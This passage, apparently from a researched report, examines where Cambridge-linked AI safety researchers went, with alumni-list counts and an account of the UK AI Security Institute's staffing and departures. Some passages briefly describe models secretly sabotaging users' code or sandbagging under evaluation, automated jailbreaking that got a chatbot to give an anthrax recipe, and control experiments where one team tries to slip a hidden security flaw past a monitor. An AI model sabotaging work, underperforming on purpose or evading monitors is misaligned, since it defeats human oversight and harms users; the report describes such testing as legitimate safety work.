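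The record is less complete for the rest of the group. The Computational and Biological Learning Lab's page *Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui*, now several years old, lists Siddiqui as a first-year student of Krueger's. Open Philanthropy listed Langosco as a student of his in 2022. It is unconfirmed whether either has finished or where they work now. A fifth student, Nitarshan Rajkumar, went to work for the government. Two of the seven students Trazzi counted remain unidentified, so nobody outside the university can calculate how many completed their degrees or left the UK.

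The evidence suggests that at least two of the students already at Cambridge could manage the disruption. The greater loss was to prospective students who never got to start. A group of seven students, each taking about four years, can admit just under two a year. At that rate, Cambridge lost roughly five places in Krueger's lab over the three intakes from October 2024 to October 2026. The loss could be smaller, because some of those applicants probably found other supervisors, at Cambridge or elsewhere.

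At least one new PhD place at Cambridge is in a similar area. C2D3's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* will begin with chain-of-thought faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a language model writes down is the reasoning that produces its answer. The funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had also backed Krueger. It was therefore willing to pay for safety research at Cambridge after he left, provided that someone there could supervise it. The first year and a half of the project is fixed in advance, so the student will have less freedom than members of Krueger's group did.

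### What Krueger has said about academia

Krueger does not appear to have published a reason for leaving Cambridge, but he was sceptical about what academic research could achieve long before he founded Evitable. "I don't think alignment is a problem that can be solved," he told Trazzi in the interview published in January 2023. He thought researchers could keep improving their methods but were unlikely to make AI safe enough to rule out human extinction.

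Krueger thought much of the danger came from decisions about building and releasing AI. If a company has two versions of a model, and the safer one is slower and less profitable, pressure from competitors gives it a reason to release the riskier one. Better research might narrow the gap, but the company would still have that reason as long as any gap remained. He concluded that people would need to agree not to develop or release certain systems, and that such an agreement would need wide support among academics and the public.

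On this view, universities were useful because they could reach sceptics. Krueger wanted to reduce the mutual lack of understanding he saw between machine learning researchers and people worried about extinction. Gleave had hoped for much the same effect when he recommended the 2021 grant. An academic lab could bring safety into ordinary machine learning conferences and departments in a way that a campaign group cannot.

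While at Cambridge, Krueger wrote in a statement preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" part in meeting the challenge of advanced AI. By November 2025 he was arguing that the obstacles to stopping superintelligence were "political, not technical". He has since appeared publicly in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to one of his blog posts. These views explain why he would put campaigning ahead of research, but not why he moved from one university to another a year earlier, since he could have held all of them while staying in Cambridge.

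### David Duvenaud at Toronto

David Duvenaud completed his PhD in Cambridge's Machine Learning Group in 2014, did postdoctoral research at Harvard and joined the University of Toronto's faculty in 2016. He left Cambridge as a new graduate, so the university did not lose an established researcher.

He was not an alignment researcher when he left, either. His thesis was on Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method, and his best-known work at Toronto was on a new type of neural network. He turned to AI safety years later. Listing him as an alignment researcher whom the UK lost in 2014 would credit Cambridge with expertise he had not yet developed. The UK lost a capable machine learning researcher who might also have turned to AI safety at a British university.

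Duvenaud later spent an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, in about 2023 and 2024, where he led a team that tested models for signs of dangerous behaviour. Among other things, the team tested whether a model could secretly undermine its users, for instance by slipping errors into their code or by performing badly on purpose when examined. He then returned to Toronto with experience of testing models inside the company that built them. Canadian universities, like British ones, therefore have to compete with frontier developers for researchers, and an academic who moves abroad may later join a company.

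His work and Krueger's have since converged, and in January 2025 they and four others published a paper together. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover by AI. Governments and companies look after people's interests partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI could supply most of what people now provide, that reason would weaken, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

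## The alumni list: where former members of the Machine Learning Group work

The University of Cambridge's public list of the Machine Learning Group's former members has 109 people, including David Krueger and David Duvenaud, and gives jobs for nearly all of them. In the July 2026 copy, 45 work at universities or academic institutes, but only 12 of them are in the UK. Another 31 work at five large technology companies, including 20 at Google or OpenAI. Foreign universities and institutes therefore employ 33 former members, more than Google and OpenAI combined.

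### Counting the entries

The count uses every entry as written, even if it looks out of date. Each person counts once, under the first employer listed, so Ryan Adams, whose entry reads "Harvard University, also at Twitter Cortex", counts as a Harvard academic. Google DeepMind counts as Google. Academic research institutes, such as Mila in Montreal and the Max Planck institutes in Germany, count as universities. Three entries have no job and a fourth has only "Researcher", so all four count as having no usable destination. Everyone else goes under "elsewhere".

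| Destination | People | Share of 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Google or Google DeepMind | 18 | 16.5% |
| Microsoft | 5 | 4.6% |
| Meta | 3 | 2.8% |
| Apple | 3 | 2.8% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1.8% |
| UK universities | 12 | 11.0% |
| US universities | 14 | 12.8% |
| Canadian universities and institutes | 6 | 5.5% |
| Universities and institutes in other countries | 13 | 11.9% |
| Elsewhere | 29 | 26.6% |
| No usable destination | 4 | 3.7% |

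A few people could be classified differently. Three in the "elsewhere" row work for sister companies of Google: two at Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and one at Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Adding them would raise Google's total from 18 to 21. Chaochao Lu's employer, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could count as an academic institute, which would raise the number of academics abroad from 33 to 34. Meta also trains large general-purpose models, and counting it as a frontier developer alongside Google and OpenAI would raise that group's total from 20 to 23, still fewer than the number at foreign universities.

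The 29 people elsewhere also outnumber those at Google and OpenAI. Five work in drug discovery or biotechnology, and three work on self-driving cars. Ed Snelson is head of data science at Marks and Spencer, and Andrew McHutchon has the same title at McLaren Racing. UK universities would have had to compete for many of these people even if no company had been building frontier models.

The list shows no former members at Anthropic or AISI. The AISI gap is misleading, because Nitarshan Rajkumar, whose entry is blank, went to work for the government.

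### What the entries leave out

The alumni list doesn't give members' ranks at Cambridge, so readers can't use it to count the supervisors the university has lost. Krueger left as an assistant professor, Alexander Terenin as a postdoctoral researcher and Duvenaud as a doctoral student, but their entries look alike. Only Krueger's move was a full departure by a supervisor, while the other two left temporary positions.

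The alumni list is a particularly poor guide to senior staff who join companies. It omits both of the Cambridge academics who took senior research posts at Google DeepMind. Zoubin Ghahramani is not a former member because he still holds his chair, and Samuel Albanie isn't listed either.

The entries have no start or end dates, so they can't show whether moves to companies have become more common. They also rarely give a country. Only four of the 31 people at the large technology companies have a city beside their employer's name, two in Cambridge and two in Zurich. The other 27 could be in London or California. Their location makes little difference to doctoral applicants, but it matters for teaching and joint projects, which are easier to arrange with someone nearby.

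The list also doesn't record where people came from. Alex Davies, now at Google DeepMind, grew up in Brisbane and came to Cambridge for his PhD, according to a profile on the University of Cambridge's engineering site. If he had then returned to Australia to work at a university, he would have appeared among the academics abroad, even though the UK would have had no fewer researchers than before he came. Some of the 33 academics abroad may have come to the UK to study and then gone home.

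Former members seem to write at least some of the entries themselves. Austin Tripp's ends with a note that it was correct in 2025 and that readers should check "my website" for current information. A list built this way tends to be most accurate for people who stay in touch with the group. Someone who left research has less reason to send an update, so the share of academic jobs on the list may be too high.

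### How old the entries are

Some entries look dated because they use old company names. The list gives David Lopez-Paz's employer as "Facebook AI Research", although Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. It also gives Ryan Adams's second employer as Twitter, which became X in 2023. An old name doesn't prove that the person has moved, but it suggests that nobody has revised the entry for years.

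Comparing seven entries with other records gives a more direct test. Four were out of date.

| Person | Entry in July 2026 | Other record | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | OpenAI, head of preparedness | OpenAI, head of recruiting by July 2025 | None |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | FAR AI, research scientist | Independent researcher by December 2025 | None |
| David Janz | University of Alberta, postdoc | University of Oxford, fellow | One from Canada to the UK |
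| Alexander Terenin | Cornell University, assistant research professor | Has left academia | One from the US to no usable destination |
| Alex Davies | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, undated | None |
| David Krueger | Mila | University of Montreal and Mila, on leave for 2026 | None |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | University of Toronto | None |

Most of these seven people are included because their careers bear on safety research or because they have written about their moves, so we can't infer from their four outdated entries that the same proportion of all 109 are out of date. A fair estimate would require checking perhaps 30 randomly chosen names against their current employers' pages.

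Janz's case is the most encouraging for UK universities. He took his first degree at Oxford and his PhD at Cambridge, then worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. He is now Florence Nightingale Bicentenary Fellow in Statistics at Oxford, according to his page there, *David Janz*, where he invites prospective doctoral students in machine learning theory to email him. He works on machine learning theory rather than safety, studying how a program should choose when it learns only from the results of its own choices, as in a medical trial where doctors decide at each stage whether to continue. Still, his return shows that a postdoctoral job abroad can be a stage in a British academic career. At least eight of the 33 academics abroad are listed in postdoctoral jobs.

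Terenin was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge and then joined the faculty at Cornell. He writes on his website, which has an essay from March 2026, that he has decided to leave academia "in order to pursue something new". He doesn't name a new employer, so adding him to the total for companies would be a guess.

With these corrections, 13 former members work at UK universities instead of 12, 31 work for academic employers abroad instead of 33, and five have no usable destination. Half of the out-of-date entries don't affect the totals, because Quiñonero Candela stayed at OpenAI and Garriga-Alonso is still counted under "elsewhere".

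Outdated entries probably don't explain why the list shows more academics at foreign universities than at British ones. In the original count, 11 of the 33 academics abroad would have to be at UK universities already for the order to reverse. Google's lead over UK universities is much less secure, because the totals would be equal if three of its 18 people had moved to British universities.

### Which of them work on safety

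Of the 20 people at Google and OpenAI, only Quiñonero Candela has a job title on the list that refers to safety. Most of the others are research scientists, a title that covers people who study deception in language models as well as people who make models faster. The list therefore can't show how many of them do safety research.

Davies is one of the alumni whose work is public. His doctorate, like Duvenaud's, was on Gaussian processes. He then joined Google in Silicon Valley, where he helped product engineers across the company use machine learning. After three years he moved to DeepMind in London, citing the company's values and its chief executive as attractions. He first worked on making phone batteries last longer, then joined the science team to work on using AI in mathematics. None of this is technical safety research as defined here, so although his entry counts towards a frontier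 developer's total, it is not evidence that the UK lost a safety researcher.

Quiñonero Candela did work on safety, but his connection with Cambridge is slight. His biography in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), the record of a public talk he gave that July, mentions guest lectures at the university and research at Microsoft's laboratory in the city. He earned his PhD from the Technical University of Denmark, doing part of it at a Max Planck institute in Germany, where he stayed as a postdoctoral researcher. He then worked at Microsoft, spent ten years at Facebook and two at LinkedIn, and joined OpenAI in about early 2024. The biography doesn't mention a post in the Machine Learning Group, so it is unclear why he is on its list. UK universities did not lose a supervisor when he joined OpenAI, because he had been working for companies for well over a decade.

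Quiñonero Candela began on a small team that studied how people interact with AI, and took over OpenAI's preparedness team in July 2024. The team tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a new biological weapon or carry out a sophisticated cyber-attack, or by pursuing objectives that people can't control. He said he liked the team's quantitative approach, which replaced discussions based on general impressions with tests that gave measurable results.

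He held the job for less than a year. In the first half of 2025 he became an intern on OpenAI's healthcare team, where he wrote tests of how well models answer medical questions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the move from his announcement, in which he said management had left him increasingly disconnected from practical work. By July he was head of recruiting, a post he said he took out of a sense of mission after the company's head of personnel suggested it over dinner.

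SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that December that OpenAI's preparedness work had no dedicated permanent head after he left, and that the company was advertising the post at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. In February 2026, OpenAI filled the post from a competitor rather than a university, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026).

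As OpenAI's head of recruiting, Quiñonero Candela grouped people's reasons for joining into four: its mission, its culture, the chance to work at the cutting edge (which included computing power), and colleagues. He was addressing possible applicants and had good reason to leave out pay, so his list is better evidence of how the company presents itself than of why people accept its offers.

### Garriga-Alonso and safety work outside the large companies

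The "elsewhere" row has more visible safety work than the rows for Google and OpenAI. Mateo Rojas-Carulla co-founded Lakera, which makes software to protect AI systems from attack. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, listed at the safety nonprofit FAR AI, has worked mostly on interpretability since leaving Cambridge.

Carl Rasmussen supervised his PhD on Bayesian neural networks. He was already interested in safety by 2019, when he helped organise a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR. He may be the kind of student Adam Gleave had in mind, who wanted to work on safety but trained in a laboratory that studied something else. Bayesian neural networks are, however, relevant to safety under a broad definition.

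After Cambridge, Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and then at the nonprofit FAR AI, whose page *Adrià Garriga-Alonso* describes his job there in the past tense. By December 2025 he was an independent researcher, according to MATS's page of the same name, which also lists him as a mentor based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Like Krueger, he can therefore help train newcomers through MATS, although neither is currently taking new doctoral students in the UK.

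Some of his research concerns circuits, the small parts of a neural network that seem to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers used to search for them mostly by hand. In 2023 Garriga-Alonso and colleagues divided the search into three steps and automated one of them, and their methods found circuits that people had already identified by hand. But a 2024 paper listed on his FAR AI page tested three known circuits on inputs chosen to expose their faults, and two of them failed to match the full model even on harmless inputs. An explanation of a model can therefore look convincing on ordinary examples and still be incomplete, which matters if a developer wants to use it as a safety check.

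He also studied a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The program sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, using the extra moves to work out a plan, even though its training penalised delay. The researchers found a representation of that plan inside the network and could use it to predict the program's actions about 50 steps ahead. If the same could be done for more powerful systems, people might be able to see a system's plan before it acted.

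The page also lists the study of planning in Sokoban that Thomas Bush and Usman Anwar led in Krueger's laboratory. Garriga-Alonso had left the university by the time the study appeared. Cambridge had lost a possible future supervisor, but he still contributed to its research, and his knowledge was useful to people training there.

He explains why he chose the subject on the Future of Life Institute's *Adrià Garriga Alonso* page. He argues that AI will probably surpass people at tasks such as technological research within a few decades, and that nobody knows how to train it to pursue human values reliably. He doesn't say there why he left Cambridge or why he chose nonprofits over a university.

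### Sharma at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma went from a Cambridge degree to leading safety research at a frontier developer, but he is not on the list. He took a master's in information and computer engineering, graduated top of his year and wrote his final project on Bayesian inference and differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing details about individuals. He then did a PhD at Oxford. One of his supervisors there, Eric Nalisnick, is on the list and now works at Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

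At Oxford, Sharma first built Bayesian models of how measures such as school closures affected the spread of Covid-19. He later turned to neural networks and to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. He was therefore able to move from Bayesian statistics to a central problem in alignment research during a doctorate at a British university. Cambridge had lost him as a possible doctoral student, but he stayed in UK academia until he finished at Oxford.

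Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its safeguards research team from the team's launch in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* (2026). The team's work on preventing misuse included constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what a model may and may not help with. They check both the user's request and the model's answer. If a request for help with a biological weapon gets through because it is worded as fiction, the check on the answer can still block it.

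Anthropic also put some of his team's defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use. This is one advantage of doing such research at a developer, since academics can't decide whether a company adopts the methods they publish. University researchers would also find it hard to study private conversations in the large numbers that some safety questions require. Sharma's last published study at Anthropic examined chatbot conversations that may distort users' views of reality, particularly about relationships and wellness. It found thousands of potentially harmful conversations a day, though severe cases were rare.

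He left on 9 February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people in organisations "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also warned of several connected global crises, of which AI was only one. He did not know what he would do next, but hoped to explore a degree in poetry and to work in writing and community building.

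Sharma and Quiñonero Candela both left senior safety posts. Sharma resigned, and neither a university nor another developer gained from his departure, at least at first. Quiñonero Candela changed jobs within his company. A count of researchers who join frontier developers will overstate how much safety work those companies gain unless it also tracks what the researchers do afterwards.

### First jobs and the master's course

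The alumni list gives each person's latest known job, so it doesn't show where graduates go first. For example, Duvenaud went to Harvard before he joined Toronto, and Davies worked in California before he joined DeepMind in London. A table of first jobs would put both in the United States.

Cambridge's master's course in machine learning could show more clearly where people go, since all its students leave after eleven months. The course received about 600 applications for around 40 places in 2023–24, according to the University of Cambridge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It planned to admit between 35 and 45 students in 2025–26, more than the 31 former members of the group at all five large technology companies combined.

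The university expects successful students to be strong candidates for a PhD "at Cambridge or any other top university". It schedules some assessment early so that academics can write references before doctoral applications close. But it does not publish how many students go on to a PhD, or how many of those stay in the UK, so the balance between doctorates and jobs in industry could have changed greatly without any public sign.

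Individual examples can't make up for the missing data. Cambridge's *Meet Former Students* page names six people from four years of the course. If each year had about 40 students, that is less than 4 per cent of them, and the university presumably chose people who would appeal to applicants. Two other graduates stayed in British academia. Bush went to Oxford for his doctorate, and Arielle Rosinski, who appears on Cambridge's alumni page for the wider Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory, became a graduate student at University College London. Academic websites are more likely to list graduates like these than a classmate who joined a bank.

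That alumni page has only seven entries, including summer interns, far fewer than the Machine Learning Group's list, and is marked "non-exhaustive". It does give some dates: Ross Clarke, whose entry on the main list is blank, was there from 2018 to 2024. It also includes Yongchao Huang, now a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, who is missing from the main list. He may have belonged to the half of the laboratory that studies the brain, or the main list may undercount former members who found academic jobs in the UK.

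The official Graduate Outcomes survey, which graduates of UK universities receive about 15 months after they finish, covers far more people and records early jobs more systematically than any departmental website. However, it classifies jobs by broad occupation and industry. A Cambridge graduate who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour could have the same occupation code as one who writes software for an online shop, so even a complete set of answers from Cambridge would not show how many graduates work on safety.

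## Government records: Cambridge researchers in the AI Security Institute

The Machine Learning Group's alumni list shows nobody at AISI, but the government's own progress reports name three people with Cambridge connections. Yarin Gal is a former member of the group who teaches at Oxford, David Krueger was running his alignment lab at Cambridge, and Nitarshan Rajkumar was one of Krueger's doctoral students. None of them gave up academia to join the government. Gal kept his Oxford post, Krueger returned to academia within about six months, and Rajkumar paused his PhD.

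### A doctoral student in the ministry

Rajkumar arrived first. Before Cambridge, he was a software engineer in San Francisco and an AI researcher at Mila in Montreal. Ferenc Huszár and Krueger jointly supervised his PhD, and a Twitter scholarship paid for it, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* page. He used experiments to study how deep learning works, especially in large models, and was interested in policy on the development of AGI.

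In April 2023 Rajkumar put his PhD on hold to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government announced the taskforce that became AISI in the same month, with £100 million of funding, Computer Weekly reported. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field, was then the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

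As an adviser to Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, Rajkumar worked mainly on building public institutions. He and Hogarth began hiring the Taskforce's researchers that July. He also helped set up AISI, the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI Research Resource, which provides public supercomputers. The government meant its £1.5 billion investment in computing to support academics as well as its own staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Cambridge lost some of a doctoral student's time, but his work may have given researchers at many UK universities access to computing.

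He left the civil service in August 2024. In his announcement, which appears in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, he mentioned two years of work and gave no reason for leaving. Only sixteen months had passed since April 2023, and UKTN also credits him with advising the department's predecessor, so he had probably started working for the government before he interrupted his PhD.

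His next known posts were in policy. A November 2025 copy of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* page lists him as a visiting fellow at Oxford and a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under EU law. It also describes him as a PhD candidate at Cambridge, though whether he has finished the degree is unconfirmed. Krueger left Cambridge a month after Rajkumar left the government, so Rajkumar could not simply return to the lab he had joined, though Huszár was still at Cambridge.

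### Gal's second job

The Taskforce announced Gal's appointment as research director on 7 September 2023 and said that he would remain an associate professor at Oxford, where he leads a machine learning group. He was the first person to hold the title, according to *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, an announcement by Christ Church, his Oxford college. Oxford therefore kept him as a supervisor. Gal had already left Cambridge, so it did not lose a researcher through the appointment.

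Gal was still one of three research directors in May 2024. By June 2026 the leadership list on the AI Security Institute's *About* page included the other two, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, but not him. He had probably stepped down by then, although the list covers only a few senior people and neither AISI nor Oxford seems to have announced an end date. It is unclear how he divided his time between the two jobs, so he may have done less supervision at Oxford than his title suggests.

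### How long Krueger worked for the government

The records differ on Krueger's role and how long he served. In September 2023 the Taskforce said that he would be "working with" it as it planned its research before the Bletchley summit, and gave only his Cambridge title. On 5 February 2024, in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) thanked him for "a brilliant six months" and announced that he was returning to academia and advocacy. Krueger's CV lists him as a research director from September to December 2023, four months at most. CIFAR also calls him a former research director.

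Hogarth was already recruiting in July, so Krueger may have helped informally over the summer before a formal appointment began in September, which would explain the difference in length. Hogarth may also have counted the weeks up to his announcement, or rounded up in a paragraph of thanks.

Krueger's title is harder to reconcile. Hogarth's report refers to Gal, Irving and Summerfield as "our three Research Directors", says that Rumman Chowdhury had been announced as another in October, and calls Krueger an assistant professor. All the documents could be accurate if he received the title after the September report and gave it up before the February one. Krueger presumably knows the terms of his own appointment, so his CV is the better source for the formal dates, but a contract or staff list would settle the matter.

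By either account, he worked in government for six months at most and kept his Cambridge job. His doctoral students may have seen less of him that autumn. The records don't show whether he worked for the Taskforce full time, or whether the government paid Cambridge for his absence.

Krueger left Cambridge in September 2024, about seven months after Hogarth's announcement. He has not published a reason, so the order of events is not evidence that government work led him to leave.

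### From one researcher to more than a hundred

AISI has grown quickly, although its published figures do not all count the same people.

| Date | Staff reported |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 AI researcher in the department |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 researchers |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

The figure of 14 comes from an answer to an MP, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The answer calls the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name it had only from September to November 2023. The "technical staff" in the last row may include engineers whom the earlier counts left out. If so, the table overstates the growth in researchers.

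In February 2024 Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The team grew by about two people a month that spring, and at that pace it would have reached only about 45 by December. No later progress report gives a figure for December, so it is unclear whether AISI met the target. Between May 2024 and June 2026 it grew by an average of nearly three people a month.

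The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. That figure probably covers only technical staff, since AISI lists separate policy, operations and strategy teams. If so, AISI's technical staff is more than twice the size of the Machine Learning Group, which has about 40 researchers, including doctoral students.

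Hogarth's main measure of progress was instead the total number of years that staff had spent working on frontier AI. The total was over 50 in September 2023. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) put it at 150 by the end of October, when the research team had also tripled in size, and it had reached 168 by January. This measures the expertise AISI had gathered, but in those first months its staff had gained nearly all of it elsewhere. Hiring a researcher from a London university raises AISI's total but not the UK's. A hire adds to the UK's total only if they come from abroad, as Xander Davies did. He leads AISI's red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and he chose the job over one in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

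AISI will probably keep growing. It has a budget of £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its place in government is less settled. In summer 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that AISI belonged to and moved science into a larger business department. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the change to take twelve months and asked for assurances that AISI would not lose momentum.

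### How many came from Cambridge

AISI does not publish where its staff studied or worked before, so the three Cambridge researchers named in its early reports are a minimum. They are also a poor basis for estimating the total, because the reports name directors and well-known advisers but not junior engineers. Of the three, Krueger and Rajkumar have left, and Gal is no longer on the leadership list. That leaves no confirmed Cambridge researchers at AISI today, but the actual number is almost certainly higher, since the institute has more than 100 technical staff and is an hour from Cambridge by train.

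The AI Security Institute seems to have drawn more on Oxford than on Cambridge for its senior staff. In July 2026 its home page mentioned people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, but not Cambridge, and two of its three research directors in 2024 were Oxford academics. The sentence on the home page was written to attract applicants, though, and is no guide to the rest of the staff.

A proper count could start by listing everyone who gave AISI as an affiliation on a paper in a particular year, then checking each name against Cambridge's thesis catalogue and old staff pages. It should count doctoral graduates separately from former lecturers. The result would still be too low. The Star reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and people who work on that research may publish little.

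### Routes into the institute

Most people who join the AI Security Institute presumably apply for a job there. In October 2026 its job board had eight openings. At least four were expressions of interest, which usually means that candidates register for possible future posts. One was for research directors. Another opening, in the alignment section, was for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

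People outside AISI have also worried about recruitment. In May 2024, according to Research Professional News, a House of Commons committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but asked the next government to keep giving the institute the power to recruit the staff it needs. Two years later, The Star described recruiting as a challenge because AI companies pay far more.

Researchers can also join AISI on secondment. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, came to the Taskforce this way in 2023 to develop tests of AI's effects on society. In May 2024 the British and Canadian governments agreed to allow secondments between their institutes. Cambridge's leave rules also allow secondments, but there is no public record of a Cambridge researcher using one to join AISI.

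A part-time academic post like Gal's harms a university least if the government job really is part-time. The known cases all involve senior people. Postdoctoral researchers would find it much harder to split their week between two employers, because a grant usually pays for a set amount of work on one project. Junior staff who join AISI therefore probably have to leave the university.

### Why Irving joined and why he is leaving

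Geoffrey Irving has no known connection with Cambridge, but he has worked for companies and the government and has written about both. He is best known for his work on debate, the scalable oversight method, and led a safety team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. By the end of 2024 he had left Google DeepMind for the government, and Samuel Albanie, who works on the same group of problems, had left Cambridge for Google DeepMind. There is no evidence that Albanie replaced Irving, but the two moves left the university with one fewer researcher and the government institute with one more.

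Irving agreed to join AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, an article for the institute's website, he argued that coordination on AI was important and did not get enough resources. He became chief scientist, and in May 2026 he described the job in *Reflections on AISI*, where he also announced that he was leaving.

At first he spent about 80 per cent of his time as a technical adviser on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon because filters block the dangerous answers. That argument depends on the filters working, so somebody has to test them.

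AISI started a safety case team and later split it up, because different risks turned out to need different kinds of research. Developers already agree that people might misuse models to make weapons and have defences in place, so AISI can attack those defences directly. The Star described four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe.

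Loss of control is harder to study because experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to work against the people running it. When AISI began researching this, no developer had defences to attack, so the researchers had to simulate them. One team would design a monitor, for example to catch a model hiding a security flaw in a program, and another would try to get the flaw past it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced broadly similar monitors. Irving considers alignment harder still. He spent four-fifths of his time advising teams across the institute and kept the rest for specialised work, which by the end was mainly on alignment.

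He also changed his mind about where safety research can be done. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical work he cared about belonged in companies, and he expected to concentrate on policy. He now calls that "a bad take". Some research, such as training at full scale or examining every part of the newest models, is easier inside a company. But he thinks company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that those strategies may not be enough.

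Irving makes this argument as someone who has led teams on both sides, but he was about to found an independent organisation and had an interest in the conclusion. The argument should also apply to universities, since they are independent of the developers. However, Irving writes about "third-party safety research orgs", and he is starting a nonprofit for alignment research rather than taking an academic post.

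Accounts differ on how much AISI can see of the companies' work. The Star reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how developers train their leading models, while AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be partly right if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. Some alignment research would then be as difficult at AISI as at Cambridge.

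Irving is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and will continue to advise AISI. He called the role his favourite job so far and invited experienced researchers to apply for it.

### Who leaves, and for where

AISI does not appear to publish turnover figures. The following departures and changes of role are on public record.

| Person | Role in government | Next known post |
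|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Research director by his own account, 2023 | Returned to his Cambridge lab |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director, announced October 2023 | Other projects in the field, by February 2024 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Ministerial adviser who helped create AISI, until August 2024 | Visiting fellow at Oxford and Cambridge PhD candidate |
| Antony Declercq | Head of institutional strategy; dates unconfirmed | RAND Europe |
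| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser; dates unconfirmed | Constellation Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist; announced his departure in May 2026 | New nonprofit in California, while advising AISI |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, until the end of September 2026 | Vice-chair of AISI and part-time fellow at Stanford |

None of these seven people went to a frontier developer, and three took or resumed university roles. But the list is biased towards senior staff and people whose new employers publish biographies, so it could miss an engineer who left AISI for Anthropic and mentioned the move only on a social network. Declercq and Wallich worked on policy and risk advice rather than technical research, so their moves are weak evidence of where AISI's machine learning specialists go.

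Declercq now studies how governments can regulate frontier AI, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. Wallich runs research programmes at a US nonprofit and mentors safety researchers in the US and the UK, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Wallich's mentoring, like Krueger's and Albanie's work with MATS, trains researchers outside universities.

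Leung joined the government from OpenAI in October 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her later move to personal circumstances and says that her fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution is part-time. With Irving also leaving, AISI has had to replace its two most senior technical leaders in one year. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June. By the end of November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who together wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

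Some turnover was always likely. Several employees described their time at AISI to The Star as a "tour of duty". This turnover could help universities if researchers took their experience of testing unreleased models into academic jobs, but Krueger is the only one of the seven known to have returned to a supervisory post, and he resigned within the year.

The closest case to a move from AISI to a frontier developer is that of Matt Clifford, an adviser who was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. By September 2026 he had accepted a job managing international affairs at Anthropic. He then resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, after an MP objected to a conflict of interest (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Taskforce's appointments came under the government's business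 appointment rules, which can delay or limit the jobs that officials take when they leave. A researcher who wants to go from AISI to a company whose models AISI tests may therefore have to wait, while a return to a university is less likely to raise a conflict.

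## Statistical studies of researchers who leave universities for companies

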